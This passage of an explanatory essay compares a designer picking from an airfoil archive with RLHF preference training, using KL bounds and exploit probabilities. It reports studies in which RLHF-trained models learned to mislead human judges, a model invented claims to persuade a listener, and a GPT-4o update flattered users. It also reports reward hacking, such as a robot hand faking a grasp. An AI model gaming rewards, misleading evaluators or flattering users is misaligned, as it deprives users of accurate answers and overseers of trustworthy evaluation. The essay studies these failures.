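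*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, which ordinary checks of agreement between raters would not remove. A designer can also be biased, for example towards smooth shapes. But if they choose only once, the bias affects only which airfoil they take and leaves the other 576 unchanged.

### How much selection one choice adds

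A person who chooses among many designs also applies some selection pressure, and it is possible to put an upper limit on it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same quantity as in the penalty on the language model. It compares the probability of each result before selection, p(y), with its probability afterward, q(y):

KL = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]

The divergence, measured in nats, is the average logarithm of the factor by which each result's probability has changed, weighted by how often the result now occurs. If selection rules out half of the equally likely results and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

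Suppose a generator produces N independent samples and a person keeps the one they like best. Compared with taking a single sample, this shifts the distribution by at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

This can be derived by giving each sample a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of all possible samples that the person likes less. A single random sample is equally likely to have any rank, so its probability density is 1. The best of N samples has density N·uᴺ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average of ln(N·uᴺ⁻¹) over the best of N samples, which equals ln N plus N − 1 times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

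| Samples | Largest shift |
|---|---|
| 10, as many as a short list of prototypes | 1.40 nats |
| 577, as many as the airfoils in the SAIL experiments | 5.36 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper limit, not the exact value researchers had long taken it to be, and that the true value can be much lower. If the generator has two equally likely outputs, for example, the shift cannot exceed 0.69 nats, even with 577 samples. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to come up twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the limit to a broader class of generators, including ones with continuous outputs such as shapes.

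Language models can move much further during training. The distance in Bai and colleagues' runs was typically below 100 nats. That is a loose limit, but to move even 20 nats by picking the best sample, the designer would have to choose among about e²¹, or 1.3 billion, samples.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL than picking the best sample does. A model at 20 nats has therefore not necessarily undergone four times as much selection as a sample chosen from 577. Some of the changes to the model may be unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-targeted change can make a large difference to behavior.

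A designer can also make a bad choice when the KL value is low. Suppose 5% of the samples are exploits and the designer finds them more attractive than everything else. The designer will then pick an exploit whenever the set contains one. With ten samples, the chance of this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, which is eight times the chance with one sample, even though the KL value is at most 1.40 nats. With 577 samples, the designer is almost certain to pick an exploit.

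#### Why an archive is different

The limit of 5.36 nats does not strictly apply to the airfoil archive, because elites are not independent samples. Many descend from the same designs, and each bin contributes only one elite. Measured from a random pick from the finished archive, always choosing the same airfoil is a shift of exactly ln 577, or 6.36 nats. With ten prototypes, always choosing the same one is a shift of 2.30 nats.

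Both figures also leave out earlier selection. The elites have already beaten other candidates on the fitness function, and the program may have scored millions of them, so most of the pressure toward exploits has acted before a designer opens the archive. The calculation does show that the designer adds little pressure, and that none of this added pressure changes how the program generates designs.

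### Does training for approval make people easier to mislead?

If a model learns to win approval, people may become worse at judging it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small language models, now several generations old. They asked people to judge answers each model had written before and after training, without telling them which were which.

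In the first task, QuALITY, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The judges were 35 people hired online, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. In the second task, APPS, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

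The team used two different reward models for the reading task. For programming they did not have enough human judgments to train one. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This table shows how often the judges accepted an answer that was wrong, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

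| Task and training reward | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, reward model from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are in percentage points. In relative terms, the judges accepted about 60% more wrong answers in both cases. People approved of the models' answers more often, although the models barely became more accurate.

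The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they did not seem to be trying less hard. But these programs were less readable, and wrong ones could pass every test a judge wrote. One program passed all of the judge's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on whether their answers were correct, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less.

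If the miss rate in the earlier example of vetting one design rose from 30% to 48%, the risk that a randomly chosen approved design is an exploit would rise from 1.7% to 2.7%. An ordinary archive search would not cause such a rise, because it is not rewarded for fooling the designer.

#### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs may have caused much of the effect. During training, the program cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could reward a convincing argument but not check it.

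Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but restored the full passages, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. This is strong evidence that the original result depends on its setup.

It is less clear which part of the setup was responsible. When the critics kept the newer model but removed the information again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The missing passages alone therefore cannot explain that pattern. The critics did not repeat the tests with human judges or retrain the models in the other two setups. They found that about a third of the programming problem descriptions had been cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

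Wen's team defends the setup as realistic in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that people with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer. This fairly describes some human feedback, but the original paper did not mention that the reward models lacked the passage. The experiment is best read as showing what can happen when a reward does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it does not show how large the effect is in ordinary preference training.

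The critics themselves accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. A newer experiment, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), demonstrates this incentive by rewarding language models only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. On test cases from the Old Bailey, the London criminal court, one model went from about one invented claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps against a stubborn listener. No people took part, and the reward explicitly favored persuasion, so the result shows that this kind of pressure leads toward invented claims, but it doesn't show how often real raters would believe them.

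A designer choosing from an archive can also lack information, since nobody can see drag in a picture of a shell. But the search keeps a shell with a false drag value because that value raises its score, whether or not the shell looks convincing. The search therefore doesn't select for errors that convince the designer, unless its fitness function is itself a model of human approval or the designer's selections feed back into the search.

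### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The case is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence that the new reward alone caused the problem.

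Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations, asked experts to try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some experts said its behavior felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have tested their impression.

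Despite these subjective concerns, the company released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call."

The A/B test was a poor check because it shared a flaw with the training. Thumbs-up ratings were part of the new reward and also among the measures OpenAI used in such tests. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better on both. Rerunning the surrogate to check an airfoil has the same problem. The expert testers provided a more independent check, even though they could not say exactly what was wrong.

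A designer who feels uneasy about a layout can leave it in the archive. At OpenAI, the people who felt uneasy about a model did not make the final decision, and others weighed their view against numbers that looked better. OpenAI has since said it will let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good.

### What preference feedback can do that a single choice cannot

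Preference feedback can be applied to cases that nobody has reviewed, whereas a designer's choice of one airfoil from an archive does not help the next person who needs a wing. Reading one response to each of the 506,000 prompts in Bai and colleagues' training would take more than 4,200 hours at 30 seconds each, or about two years of full-time work. The reward model can score them all, and the trained language model then applies what it has learned to prompts that no rater has seen.

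Preference feedback can also correct the generator. If raters can recognize invented facts and consistently reject answers that contain them, training makes such answers less common. A designer who rejects an exploit from an archive removes only that design from consideration.

When new exploits appear, developers can again collect comparisons of the latest model's responses, retrain the reward model and continue training the language model. This gives the reward model data on the responses where it was weakest. Bai and colleagues tested the idea with two datasets of equal size, one of which included responses from later models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the language model trained with the more varied data.

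Repeating the feedback process reduces exploitation only up to a point. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds and found that the reward models became harder to exploit, especially when each round kept all the earlier comparisons. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. A larger reward model, rather than people, supplied all the judgments, so the experiment shows how well repetition corrects the reward model's mistakes, not mistakes made by human raters. If people cannot see that an answer is wrong, asking them again will not help. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More comparisons from the same camera angle could have rewarded the same trick.

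Judging responses may also get harder as the model improves. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the final reward model agreed with people's choices 74% of the time on responses from the earliest models, but 67% of the time on responses from later models.

An archive has no such process for correcting its score. An engineer who passes over the bracket with too little metal around its screw holes protects this shelf, but the next search can produce the same exploit unless someone fixes the simulator.
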